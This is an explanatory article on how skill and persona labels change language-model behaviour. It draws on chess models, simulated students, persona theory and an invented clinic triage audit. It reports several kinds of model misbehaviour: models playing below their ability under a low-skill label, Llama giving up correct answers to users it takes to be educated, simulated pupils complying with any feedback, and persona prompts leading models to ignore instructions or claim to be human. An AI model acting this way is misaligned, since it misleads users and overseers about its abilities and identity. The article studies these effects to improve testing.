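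UniMaia learned this from human games paired with written prompts. The researchers used more than 2,000 templates to turn each game's details, such as the players' ratings and the opening, into a description or a request. They then rewarded the model for predicting the move that the human had made. If a player rated 900 overlooked a threat, the model was rewarded for predicting that mistake, whereas ordinary post-training discourages mistakes.

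ChessGPT's training data also paired ratings with human moves, so that pairing can't be the whole explanation. But ChessGPT had to learn chess itself from text, whereas UniMaia started with an engine that already played very well. The researchers left that engine unchanged, so training only had to teach UniMaia how a prompt should adjust the engine's preferences among moves.

How the two parts are connected also seems to matter. In an early version, the prompt entered the chess network at a single point. Letting the prompt adjust every layer and the final choice of move brought nearly two thirds of the total improvement during development. That share is only a rough guide, because the researchers made their changes one after another, so each result depends on the earlier changes.

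In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They connected Qwen3-14B, a general language model, to a chess engine and trained it on several chess tasks, including predicting the moves of human players at different skill levels. The versions in the table differ in whether they were trained and what they received from the engine.

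| Version of Qwen3-14B | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained, without an engine | 34% |
| Not trained, with the engine's advice as text | 39% |
| Trained, with the engine's advice as text | 45% |
| Trained, with the engine's internal state as well | 53% |

Training on examples of human play without an engine produced the worst result, so those examples were not enough on their own. The best version also had access to the engine's internal state, which contains much more information about a position than a short list of recommended moves. Harini and colleagues then gave this version the same position with two different ratings. Its attention concentrated on the squares involved in a checkmate when the stated rating was 2000, and spread over the pieces that could be won or lost when it was 1100. This shift is consistent with the rating affecting how the model processed the board, but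 the paper shows it for only one position, and a shift in attention doesn't prove that the chosen move changed.

Very weak players remain difficult to imitate: when a prompt stated a rating far below those in UniMaia's training data, the model reverted towards stronger play. The online chess site that supplied the games had a minimum rating of 600 for much of the period they cover, so the model had no examples of anyone weaker. Siu and Istead think the strong underlying engine probably influences the model's moves more where examples are scarce. A prompt that calls the player "a complete beginner" may therefore produce moves too strong for a beginner. UniMaia was also still sensitive to small changes in wording, and the researchers tested it only on recorded positions, not in live games.

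## Finding out why choices changed or stayed the same

Suppose a model orders 225 units as an expert shopkeeper and 180 as a novice, and repeat runs rule out chance. The novice label lowered the order, perhaps because the model imitated a beginner, took the label as an instruction to do badly, or reacted to a small change of wording. Each explanation leads to a different forecast for the next stock problem. If the order had stayed at 225, there would also be several possible explanations.

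### Four explanations of a change

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The model simulates a person of that skill | Its errors resemble those of real novices | Change the prices so that real novices would err in the other direction |
| The label acts as an instruction to make mistakes | "Make some mistakes" has the same effect without a persona | Add "Never make a mistake on purpose" to the novice prompt |
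| Any change of wording has an effect | Irrelevant personas change the order as much as "novice" does | Compare several paraphrases and irrelevant personas |
| The label makes the model use knowledge it otherwise leaves unused | The model can solve the problem without the label but often doesn't | Ask for the ordering rule separately, or ask the model to show its calculation |

The price test relies on beginners adjusting too little from average demand, 150 units, so they order less than the best amount, 225, in the original problem. The test raises the cost of a unit from 3 francs to 9 and keeps the selling price at 12. A sold unit then earns 3 francs and an unsold one loses 9, so one more unit is worth ordering only if its chance of selling is at least three in four. The best order falls to about 75, and a beginner who adjusts too little from 150 now orders too much. A model that simulates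 beginners should also switch from ordering too little to ordering too much. A model that has only become more cautious should order too little in both problems, and there is no reason to expect the switch from one that inserts arbitrary mistakes.

Real novices don't make mistakes on purpose, so a model simulating one should still order about 180 when the prompt tells it never to do so. A model that was making mistakes to comply with the prompt should go back to ordering 225. The result could mislead if the model interprets the added sentence as a request for the best possible answer, so the tester should also run "Make some mistakes" without a persona. If that produces the same errors on the same problems, the word "novice" may only have prompted the model to make mistakes.

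The possibility that a model knows a rule but doesn't use it matters most when an expert label improves its order. Suppose the model orders 190 without a persona and 225 as an expert. If it can also get 225 when a neutral prompt asks for the calculation, the label probably made it apply a rule it already knew. If it can't state or apply the rule under any other prompt, the tester should check whether the label contains a hint.

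These explanations can also be true together. The small language model trained on chess records, whose internal activity revealed the players' skill, seems both to simulate players and to leave some of its ability unused. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, the larger of two versions scored 69.6% against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish, counting draws as half a win. It scored only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves, possibly because random moves look like bad players' moves and led the model to predict more bad moves. This fits with a probe's classification of 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

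The paper then tested whether the model's estimate of skill affects its moves by changing the model's internal activity directly. It took the average activity in 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average in 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activity as it played. The score after random moves rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the score rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting the difference lowered it to 11.9%. This is much stronger evidence of an effect than the probe alone. The added activity may have had other effects, but it gave the model no new information about the game, so the model must have been playing below its ability without it.

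### Whether the errors resemble a novice's

Simulated students can get a realistic share of questions wrong but choose different wrong answers from real students. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had models play maths students at four levels, from "below basic" to "advanced". Their results predicted which questions real students would find difficult. But the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions, modestly above chance.

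*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) applied a stricter test to 502 reading questions. The popularity of each wrong answer among simulated students correlated at 0.315 with its popularity among real ones. The correlation was only 0.086 for how much more a wrong answer attracts weak students than strong ones. The models therefore reproduced some of the overall popularity of wrong answers, but very little of the difference between weak and strong students. The prompts gave only general instructions about the students, so more detailed descriptions might work better.

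Another test is to vary the feedback that a simulated pupil receives. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger should reconsider when a teacher explains borrowing, but has much less reason to when the teacher comments on a different error. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The simulated pupils dropped their errors at nearly the same high rate whatever the feedback was about, which suggests that they were complying with the teacher rather than reasoning from a misconception.

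A model can also fail selectively without simulating anyone. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026), prompts told models which maths skills a student had forgotten. When given both instructions and examples, the models failed questions on those skills and mostly kept the others. Neither instructions nor examples alone were enough to match the intended profile closely. If the prompt specifies an uneven pattern of success, producing that pattern is therefore weak evidence of simulation. The shop prompt does not mention average demand as a starting point, so an error pulled towards 150 in both price conditions would be stronger evidence.

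### Four explanations of no change

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable judgement | The model can imitate a novice's order but doesn't let the label affect its own | Ask what the novice would order, then ask for the most profitable order |
| Ignored instruction | The model gives the same order even when asked to imitate the novice | State what the novice doesn't know and ask for the novice's order |
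| Task too easy | Real novices and experts also choose alike | Use a problem on which people of different skill disagree |
| Test too small | The confidence interval includes differences that matter | Add cases until an equivalence test can give a clear answer |

When the choices look the same, the tester first checks whether the test was large enough to show that the difference is really close to zero, because the other explanations apply only if it is. The tester can then check whether a novice and an expert would choose differently in this task at all. If a unit costs 1 franc and sells for 100, and a customer has already promised to buy ten, a beginner will order ten just as an expert would, so a simulated novice that orders ten is imitating a beginner correctly.

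A model told "You are a novice shopkeeper. Make as much profit as you can" may order 225 because its judgement is stable or because it ignored the instruction. To find out which, the tester can also ask it to predict what a novice would order. If it predicts 180 but still orders 225 when the goal is profit, it has understood the label and kept it from affecting its own decision. If it answers 225 to both requests, it has either ignored the label or failed to keep its own knowledge out of the role (competence leakage). Asking the model how experienced the shopkeeper is can show whether it missed the label altogether.

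A reading test for American fifth-graders shows how these checks work together. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) told six models to answer as fifth-graders. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%, while real pupils averaged 68.7% and guessing would have scored 37.8%. The gap of almost 30 points is too large to explain by the test being small. The questions were hard enough to test imitation, since real pupils missed nearly a third of them. The prompt asked for a child's answers, so the high scores mean these two models failed to follow it. The same questions would be too easy to test whether telling a model to act as an expert helps, because GPT-5.4 could improve by at most 2.6 points.

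### How Maia-2 plays at a given rating

When a model plays worse at a lower skill level, it may have less knowledge available, or it may have the knowledge but not use it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Playing Dumb* (2026) by studying chess, where a program can check both the moves and the relevant facts about the board. They studied Maia-2, a neural network that predicts which move a human with a given rating would make.

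*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) is a chess model trained on 169 million online games. Given the current board and both players' rating categories, it predicts about 53% of human moves correctly. There are 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The network uses the same weights for every category, so a researcher can change only the rating while keeping the board and the network fixed.

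To find positions where this change matters, Jiao and colleagues kept those where Maia-2 picks a worse move at low ratings, switches to the best move at some higher rating and doesn't switch back. The move at the lowest rating also had to be a blunder, which they defined as one that cuts the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. This left 1.15 million positions.

For each rating, the researchers then trained probes to detect whether a position has a particular feature, and tested them on new positions. Probes are simple classifiers that use the network's internal activity as input. A program could work out each of the 172 features, or concepts, from the board. Most are about whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others include forks, pins and the chance to capture a queen. For each concept, half the positions had it and half didn't, so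 guessing would score 50%.

The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was about 0.6 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate when applied without adjustment at the lowest. So Maia-2 blundered at low ratings even though its internal activity still contained information about the threats.

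Two further experiments tested whether this information could help the network choose better moves. In one, the researchers retrained only the network's output layer, which turns the final internal state into a choice of move and makes up 8.2% of the parameters. They trained it to choose the best move, separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions.

In the other experiment, they left the network's weights unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They found the features most closely associated with each concept and amplified them while Maia-2 chose its move, a technique called steering. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features. The table shows how often Maia-2 then found the best move.

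| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

To check whether steering helped by adding information about the concepts, the researchers applied the original probes to the steered network. Average accuracy rose by 0.86 points (90% interval 0.73 to 0.98). The interval is just within the plus or minus 1 point that they treated as practically equivalent. They conclude that the rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses the information it has about the board, though they don't rule out other mechanisms.

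### How far the chess result goes

The selection included only positions that the unchanged network gets wrong at the lowest rating and right at the highest, which made the contrast as large as possible. The rating matters less in ordinary play. Tang and colleagues found that only about 22% of positions show a single switch from a worse move to the best one as the rating rises, even when the worse move need not be a blunder. Because the selection excluded positions that Maia-2 misjudges at every rating, the results don't explain those errors, which may come from a lack of knowledge.

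The concepts are also facts about the current board, which the network receives as input at every rating. The rating affects only how later layers combine information about the board, and each layer adds its result to that information instead of replacing it. Simple facts would therefore probably remain whatever effect the rating had.

Judgements that take more work may change with the rating. When Tang and colleagues probed the same network in 2024, simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops, were equally readable at all ratings, but Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position became easier to read as the rating rose. At low ratings, the network may therefore both leave some facts unused and evaluate the position less well. Jiao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the concepts they measured and leave planning several moves ahead to future work.

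Retraining might have taught the output layer to correct low-rated play instead of revealing information already in the network, because the layer saw the correct move for thousands of positions at every rating. To address this, Jiao and colleagues retrained the layer using only the internal states produced at the highest rating. It still found the best move in 80.0% of positions at ratings below 1200, compared with 82.8% after training at all ratings. The low-rated states must therefore contain most of the information needed to choose the move, in a form that a layer trained on high-rated states can use.

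This is a good answer to the worry that the layer had memorised how to repair low-rated states, but it doesn't fully establish whether retraining recovered knowledge the network already had or taught it something new. The researchers chose positions where the best move deals with the concept, for example by defending a threatened piece, and the low-rated blunder doesn't. A layer that learned to respond to that threat whenever possible would score well on such positions. After retraining, the share of moves that failed to address the concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1%. Layers retrained for one concept also did worse than the unchanged network on positions chosen for other concepts, at all but the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the layer recovered specific knowledge and did not become a better player in general, but the same result would also be expected if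 retraining had taught the layer a narrow habit.

Steering avoids retraining but has a similar weakness. If saving the threatened piece is always the right move, amplifying the signal for that piece should help even if the network hasn't recovered good judgement. A fairer test would include positions where the piece is under threat but the best move is elsewhere. Good judgement should lead the network to play the best move in those positions, whereas a new habit of saving threatened pieces would lead it to defend the piece anyway.

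The result may not apply to language models told to act as novices. Maia-2 takes no verbal prompts, and it learned each rating category from millions of moves by players at that level. A post-trained language model has usually had no such training for the word "novice". Jiao and colleagues state that they haven't shown the same mechanism in language models. The closest evidence comes from *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), in which models were told to avoid mentioning a concept. Probes could detect the concept in the models' internal activity even when the models successfully avoided mentioning it. But the signal was strongest in the first few layers and then faded, so it may mainly reflect the model processing the instruction.

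Probes on language models also need stricter controls. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tried to predict whether a model's written conclusions were correct. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 to 0.84. Predictions from ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, scored 0.95 to 0.97. A probe that separates good novice replies from bad ones may likewise be detecting that the bad ones are short.

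In the shop example, a simpler recovery test is possible without access to the model's internal activity. After the simulated novice orders 180, the tester ends the role-play and asks for the most profitable order, without adding any information about the problem. If the model answers 225, it could have found that order before, so a low score under a novice label doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks ability.

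### Role-play and the Assistant

Whether the model was "really" a novice when it ordered 180 depends partly on what a persona is. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes a simulator from the characters it produces. The simulator is the language model together with the software that samples from it. The characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. No single character is fixed in advance. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

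Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a guessing game in which the model says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A person would pick an object and keep it. If the user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. A model playing a novice shopkeeper should behave the same way. Asked how long the shop has been open, it might answer two months on one run and a year on the next. Shanahan and colleagues write that with such systems "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no true character underneath.

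But they were mostly describing base models, and post-training may produce something more stable. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives the Assistant a special place. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in several models' internal activity that corresponds to this default character. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists before post-training. The default is "somewhat fragile", since deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from it.

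Marks and colleagues give an example directly relevant to novice labels. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who knows the results and pretends not to, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob wouldn't be lying, even though the model would still contain the results.

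Finding unused knowledge inside a model therefore doesn't show that a character is pretending. A tester could instead ask related questions in the same conversation. Bob shouldn't know about an election in 2023 either, while a pretending Alice has no reason to hide that knowledge. In the shop example, the tester could ask the novice how many programmes to print for a concert, keeping the costs and demand the same as in the stock question. A model playing a consistent beginner should make a similar error, but one that only holds back the expert answer about stock might get it right.

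Some evidence is hard to reconcile with pure role-play. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between a harmless maths task and a request for help with mass poisoning, and had the model continue the user's text. In one version, it assigned 88% probability to the result that led to the maths task and 1% to the other. The base model was typically close to even over many versions. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Defenders of the role-play account could reply that post-training has made some traits more likely in every character. Marks and colleagues consider this possibility, along with the more worrying one that the network has acquired preferences of its own.

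The persona selection model has a different weakness: it can explain almost any behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 is 8, reasoned that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. They may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it attributes consistent behaviour to the character and inconsistent behaviour to a failure to portray it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, identifies inconsistency as a key objection to the view that such systems have coherent mental states. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an online essay, objects that the theory doesn't fully explain how AI behaves now or will behave in future. Marks and colleagues themselves expect that much longer post-training could leave more room for behaviour that doesn't come from any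 persona.

People also disagree about whether the Assistant is a role at all. *role playing vs self modelling*, another online essay, describes a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model. Lindsey pointed to an apparent symmetry between the Assistant and a character such as John F. Kennedy, whom the same model can play. A change in the shopkeeper's order can't settle this because, under either view, a prompt could change which character the model plays.

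### What a skill label can show about a model's character

To learn about a model's own tendencies, a tester needs to know what it would have done without the persona. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at 3,846 decisions in simulated stories. The researchers stopped 40 short stories and drama scripts partway through and had a model play all the main characters from there. The six models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. At each decision, they removed the character's personality and goals but kept the name, location, factual memories and story so far. Another model then rated how forceful each action was on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force, threats or deception.

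They analysed the 2,824 decisions by characters who still described themselves correctly in interviews during the story. The characters acted within the range their persona supported in 80% to 86% of cases, but the models' choices were already within that range in 72% to 81% of cases without the persona. The high rate is therefore not strong evidence that the personas were working. The persona changed the level of force, and kept it within the range, in only 7% of decisions for Gemini and 16% to 18% for the other models.

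An expert label can give the same false impression when the model already orders 225 without a persona. Testing the label is more informative when it calls for something the model wouldn't otherwise do.

Zhang and colleagues found that when the model's default choice was outside the persona's range, it was more often too mild than too forceful. One character, Isolde, said in every interview that her supremacy came before any moral restraint. Yet when her persona called for a forceful act, she chose a more cautious one, as the same model did without the persona. Across all the characters, high trait scores in the interviews did not predict that the persona would change more decisions. The interviews largely asked the model to restate what was already in its persona.

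The comparison probably overstates how much of the behaviour comes from the models themselves. The story so far remained in the prompt, and a model can infer from a character's earlier actions how that character would behave next, so some of the choices attributed to the models' defaults may still reflect the persona. Cautious models may also not be the only reason for the paper's broader finding that the simulated stories tended to stall. Only 7 of 240 ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 originals resolved their central tension, but authors usually plan for a resolution and nothing in the simulation directed the plot.

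For skill labels, this suggests testing one model in many roles on choices that have no best answer. Suppose the shop prompt doesn't ask for maximum profit, and the model orders 150 whether it acts as a novice, an expert or an experienced trader who enjoys taking risks. If other models change their orders with the role, the low order is probably a tendency of this model and not a feature of the problem. If the prompt does ask for maximum profit, an order of 225 in every role is much weaker evidence about the model's character, because any model that can do the calculation should order 225.

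## Using skill labels in deployed systems

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and non-urgent, and a developer wants the system prompt to begin "You are a senior triage nurse." The developer needs to know which decisions this label changes on the clinic's own messages and whether the new mistakes are worse than the old ones, but doesn't need to know why labels change decisions.

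### What the model makers recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, tells developers that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that even one sentence makes a difference. It makes no claim about accuracy, whereas an earlier Anthropic page called role prompting the most powerful use of a system prompt and promised "enhanced accuracy".

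The earlier page supported this promise with two examples, but neither isolates the effect of the role because both role prompts also included new facts. Without a role, Claude thought a software contract looked standard. As general counsel of a large technology company, it advised against signing, but that prompt also included the fact that the company's core data infrastructure would depend on the software, and a request for a professional opinion. In the other example, the chief financial officer prompt included the fact that investors wanted fast growth but worried about spending. The added facts alone could account for the stricter advice.

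OpenAI suggests opening the developer's instructions with an "Identity" section that covers the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals. That list doesn't include skill level, although a sample prompt for GPT-5 begins "You are a world class web developer". OpenAI's *Prompting* mentions role and tone as things to put in the system message. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers ready-made prompts for GPT-6 Astra's initiative, writing style and testing habits, but none that assigns expertise.

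Google's *Vertex AI Gemini* (2025), a guide to models that Google has since replaced, says that a persona "can improve accuracy" and reminds developers to evaluate. For Gemini 3, Google instead warns that the model adheres closely to its persona and will sometimes ignore instructions in order to maintain it. This warning fits the November 2026 study in which roles made all eight models worse at following rules.

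The newer guidance fits the evidence better than the old promises did. Roles change tone and depth, while plain expert labels have little effect on exam scores. But developers can't infer much about a particular triage system from a small average effect, and all three companies tell them to test their own prompts.

### An audit of 400 messages

The developer in this invented example runs 400 recent messages through the model, each with and without the label. The messages should have the clinic's usual mix of complaints, because emergency roles in the medical persona study improved the model's performance on suspected strokes and worsened it on routine cases. Without the label, the model marks 122 messages as urgent. With the label, 18 of those become non-urgent and 6 others become urgent, for a total of 110 urgent messages.

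In the paired test, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the label has probably made the model less likely to call a message urgent. This assumes that the developer tested only one label. If the developer had tested five, a cautious threshold would be 1%, and this result would not meet it.

The developer next runs each prompt five times to see how much the decisions vary when the prompt stays the same. Setting the temperature to zero is no longer an easy way to remove this variation. Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 for Gemini 3, because lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting when GPT-6 models reason, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Suppose two runs of the same prompt differ on 16 messages on average, and a run with the label differs from a run without it on 22.

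The label shifts decisions towards marking fewer messages as urgent, whereas changes between identical runs go in both directions about equally. The number of changes is similar in both cases. Over the five runs, the model marks an average of 121 messages as urgent without the label and 111 with it. The shift is therefore real, but probably a little smaller than it appeared in the first pair of runs.

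### Which mistakes the label makes

A fall in urgent decisions could mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies. To compare the two prompts on the first pair of runs, clinicians need to review only the 24 messages that changed, since any mistake on the other 376 is common to both prompts. They should judge each message without seeing what the model decided. Suppose they reach these verdicts:

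| Effect of the label | Really urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 18 messages moved to non-urgent | 5 | 13 |
| 6 messages moved to urgent | 2 | 4 |

The label corrects 15 errors (13 + 2) and introduces 9 new ones (5 + 4), so accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. With the label, the model catches two emergencies that it missed with the old prompt, but misses five that it had caught. A developer who looked only at accuracy would keep the label, even though the clinic would have three more missed emergencies along with nine fewer false alarms.

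The exchange is worthwhile only if a missed emergency does less harm than three false alarms. In a clinic, a false alarm might mean a phone call for a nurse, while a missed stroke can leave someone disabled, so the label should stay out of the prompt. If the same numbers came from a software help desk, where delaying an urgent ticket does about as much harm as rushing an ordinary one, keeping the label would make sense.

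The evidence on missed emergencies is thin, because a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur by chance about 45% of the time. The audit therefore hasn't shown whether the label is dangerous or safe, and the clinic loses little by leaving it out. Google's 2025 guide recommends 200 to 500 test examples for stable results, which is enough to detect a large shift in how often the model says "urgent" but not to measure a rare and serious mistake. The developer would need about 2,400 messages to reliably detect a difference of three missed emergencies per 400. Clinicians would only have to review the messages where the label changed the model's answer, which would be about 6%, or 145.

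The developer may have better options than the label. If the aim was better judgement, the prompt can state the rule an experienced nurse would apply, such as marking any message about sudden weakness or trouble speaking as urgent. That rule also needs an audit, but the developer can at least see what it requires. If the aim was a reassuring tone, the developer can use one prompt without a role to decide the urgency and a second prompt with a role to write the reply, which is a simple, fixed form of routing between prompts. The clinic's software should then act on the first decision, regardless of the reply.

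### When to repeat the audit

The result applies to one model and one prompt. OpenAI warns that even snapshots (fixed versions) within one model family can give different results. It recommends tying a live system to one snapshot and building tests to rerun at every upgrade. Anthropic advises developers to re-check any technique measured on one Claude model before using it on another.

Anthropic's guide also states that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, so emphatic wording that once made a model use its tools often enough may now make it use them too often. A skill label that had no effect on an earlier model could similarly start to affect decisions after an upgrade.

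After an upgrade, the developer should run the new model both with and without the label. Comparing the old and new models only with the label in place would mix the label's effect with every other difference between the models. The audit is also worth repeating after changes to the reasoning settings, the mix of patients, or the wording or layout of the prompt. Google's *Prompt design strategies* notes that rephrasing a prompt often changes the response even when the meaning stays the same.

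Each repeat of the audit should include new messages, because a developer who keeps adjusting the prompt until it does well on the same 400 will end up with a prompt that suits those messages. The 24 messages on which the decision changed are useful for a quick check between audits, but a new model may well change its decision on different ones.

### Labels that describe the user

The clinic's system prompt might instead contain "The user is an experienced nurse" or "The user has no medical training." Some products let users choose such a label. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) mentions duck.ai, a chat service whose settings offer user roles such as parent, professional and student. A model may also infer a user's level without being told. A sample prompt in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide asks the model to do this so that its writing fits what the reader probably knows.

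As with the stock order, this kind of label should usually change the explanation but not the decision. The developer can test this by running the same 400 messages with each user label. If urgency shifts by more than it varies between identical runs, the label may be changing the decision.

*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, an online post, describes an experiment in which a model's internal representation of the user affected more than the wording of its replies. The experiment gave Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model, conversations in which it had correctly solved a school maths problem and the user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. It steered the model's internal activity along a direction associated with the user's education and counted how often the model gave in on 1,000 problems. A follow-up swapped the answers, so that the model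 had been wrong and the user was right.

| Steering | Gave up a correct answer | Accepted a valid correction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% | 24 |
| Towards an educated user | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 |
| Towards an uneducated user | 39% | 64% | 25 |

An equally strong push in a random direction changed almost nothing, so the size of the push doesn't explain the results. But the direction might represent something besides education, such as a general tendency to agree. The experiment changed the model's internal activity directly, and a written label such as "I have a degree" could have a much weaker effect. In the clinical test with written ranks, even a specialist's wrong answers seldom persuaded the models.

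### Is it reasonable to defer to experts?

One reader of the Llama post defended the model's behaviour, arguing that a coding assistant should work out whether the person disagreeing with it is a good programmer and defer only if that person probably knows better. Another reader thought deference was sensible for a model as weak as Llama 2. They have a point, because a person's stated skill is evidence about who is likely to be right, and people often use it that way.

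The post replies that the model could have checked its answer, since the problem was arithmetic. The user gave no argument, and the model's replies were shortest when it gave in most often, which suggests that it wasn't checking. On this view, a user's skill may reasonably affect how readily a model rechecks its answer, but once it has rechecked, it should go by the result.

The last column of the table supports the reply. Without steering, the model was 24 points more likely to accept a correction when it was right than when it was wrong. Once it took the user to be educated, this difference almost disappeared, and it accepted nearly everything. That could still be a good policy if educated users were nearly always right. Let r be the share of disagreements in which the user is right, and suppose the model keeps its own answer whenever it doesn't give in. The share that end with the right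 answer is then

0.86r + 0.38(1 − r) without steering

0.995r + 0.03(1 − r) with steering towards an educated user

The second is larger only when r is above about 0.72, so deferring improves the results only if educated users are right in at least nearly three quarters of their disagreements with the model. A good programmer might well have been right that often when disagreeing with Llama 2 about difficult code, but hardly anyone would be when disagreeing with a current model about school arithmetic.

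By the same reasoning, a model used for triage should give a lot of weight to a nurse's report that a patient looks grey and is sweating, because the nurse can see the patient and the model can't. But it should check a dose even if the nurse insists it is correct. The system prompt can tell the model to use the user's profession to choose its vocabulary, and to judge factual claims by checking them where it can.

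### What models infer about a user's competence

A model may treat users differently even when the prompt doesn't label them. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, a probe of the model's internal activity distinguished expert from novice Python questions with 88% accuracy. The 400 questions were machine-written, and the probe also classified bare punctuation as expert, so it may have relied on superficial patterns. The probe did poorly on longer conversations. When a user began with a beginner's question and then asked increasingly expert ones, Gemma still called the user a novice at the end. If other models also keep their initial classification of a user, a wrong label at the top of a system prompt could be hard for the user to correct.

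*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, August 2026) measures a similar signal more carefully in three models from 2024: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Fuentes and Mueller found a direction for expertise by the same subtraction as in the chess experiment, but they replaced strong players' games with sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and weak players' games with sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." A user's expertise score is how far the model's activity lies along that direction once the model has read the prompt.

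The researchers then asked questions from 20 occupations and added a line about the user's job. In nearly all the occupations, a relevant job raised the score more than an unrelated one did. To check that the direction affects the output, they pushed the models both ways along it, which made the text harder to read one way and easier the other. In a separate task using 111 applications for an IT job, pushing against the direction cut the share of candidates Llama would hire from 95% to 41%.

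Personal details unrelated to competence also changed the score. Gemma-2-2B scored white and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian users, and Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Except for income, these differences mostly didn't appear in the reading level of the answers. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's output can miss biases that might surface later, for example after further training.

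This conclusion needs some caution. The paper also found no significant differences by gender or race in the main comparison, which weakens the claim about hidden racial bias. In the hiring task, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so the score doesn't straightforwardly measure the model's estimate of someone's competence. A researcher can also choose a push much larger than any difference a prompt produces.

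Stating the user's occupation generally reduced the differences between demographic groups, which gives developers a modest reason to include an accurate user label instead of leaving the model to guess. In Gemma-2-9B, however, stating the occupation often increased the spread of scores. An audit can test for demographic differences with little extra work by adding an age, a gender or an income to some of the 400 messages and checking that the urgency stays the same.

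### Trust and disclosure

An expert label can do harm even if it doesn't change the model's decisions. "Senior triage nurse" is a qualification the software doesn't have, and a patient who believes the label may follow a wrong answer they would otherwise have questioned.

The writing style can add to this trust. A review by Chappidi and colleagues of 113 papers on decisions made with language models cites a finding that changing the length of a model's explanations can influence how much users trust it. Expert roles tend to make answers longer and more technical, so they could plausibly raise trust without raising accuracy. Patients can't be expected to notice that accuracy hasn't improved, since even experienced clinicians in the medical persona study had little confidence in their own ratings of the reasoning.

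To measure the effect on trust, the clinic could show volunteers identical replies, some deliberately wrong, under the name "Senior triage nurse" or "Automated message sorter". If more people follow the wrong advice from the "nurse", the name caused the difference. How many people follow the correct advice also matters, because a label that made people ignore good advice would do harm too.

A more direct problem arises when a patient asks whether they are talking to a person. The honest answer breaks character, and Google's warning about Gemini 3 suggests that a model may put its persona ahead of other instructions. A developer shouldn't assume that a line such as "Always admit that you are an AI" will win this conflict. The audit should include the question in several forms, with and without the label:

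- "Are you a real nurse?"
- "How long have you worked in triage?"
- "Can I tell my doctor that a nurse said this was fine?"

The second and third questions are harder because they are worded as if the nurse were human. A model that would answer the first truthfully might stay in role and answer "Twenty years" to the second. It also helps to ask late in a conversation, when the model has already written many messages as the nurse. Even one false claim to be human is a failure, so the developer should count failures rather than accept a good overall rate.

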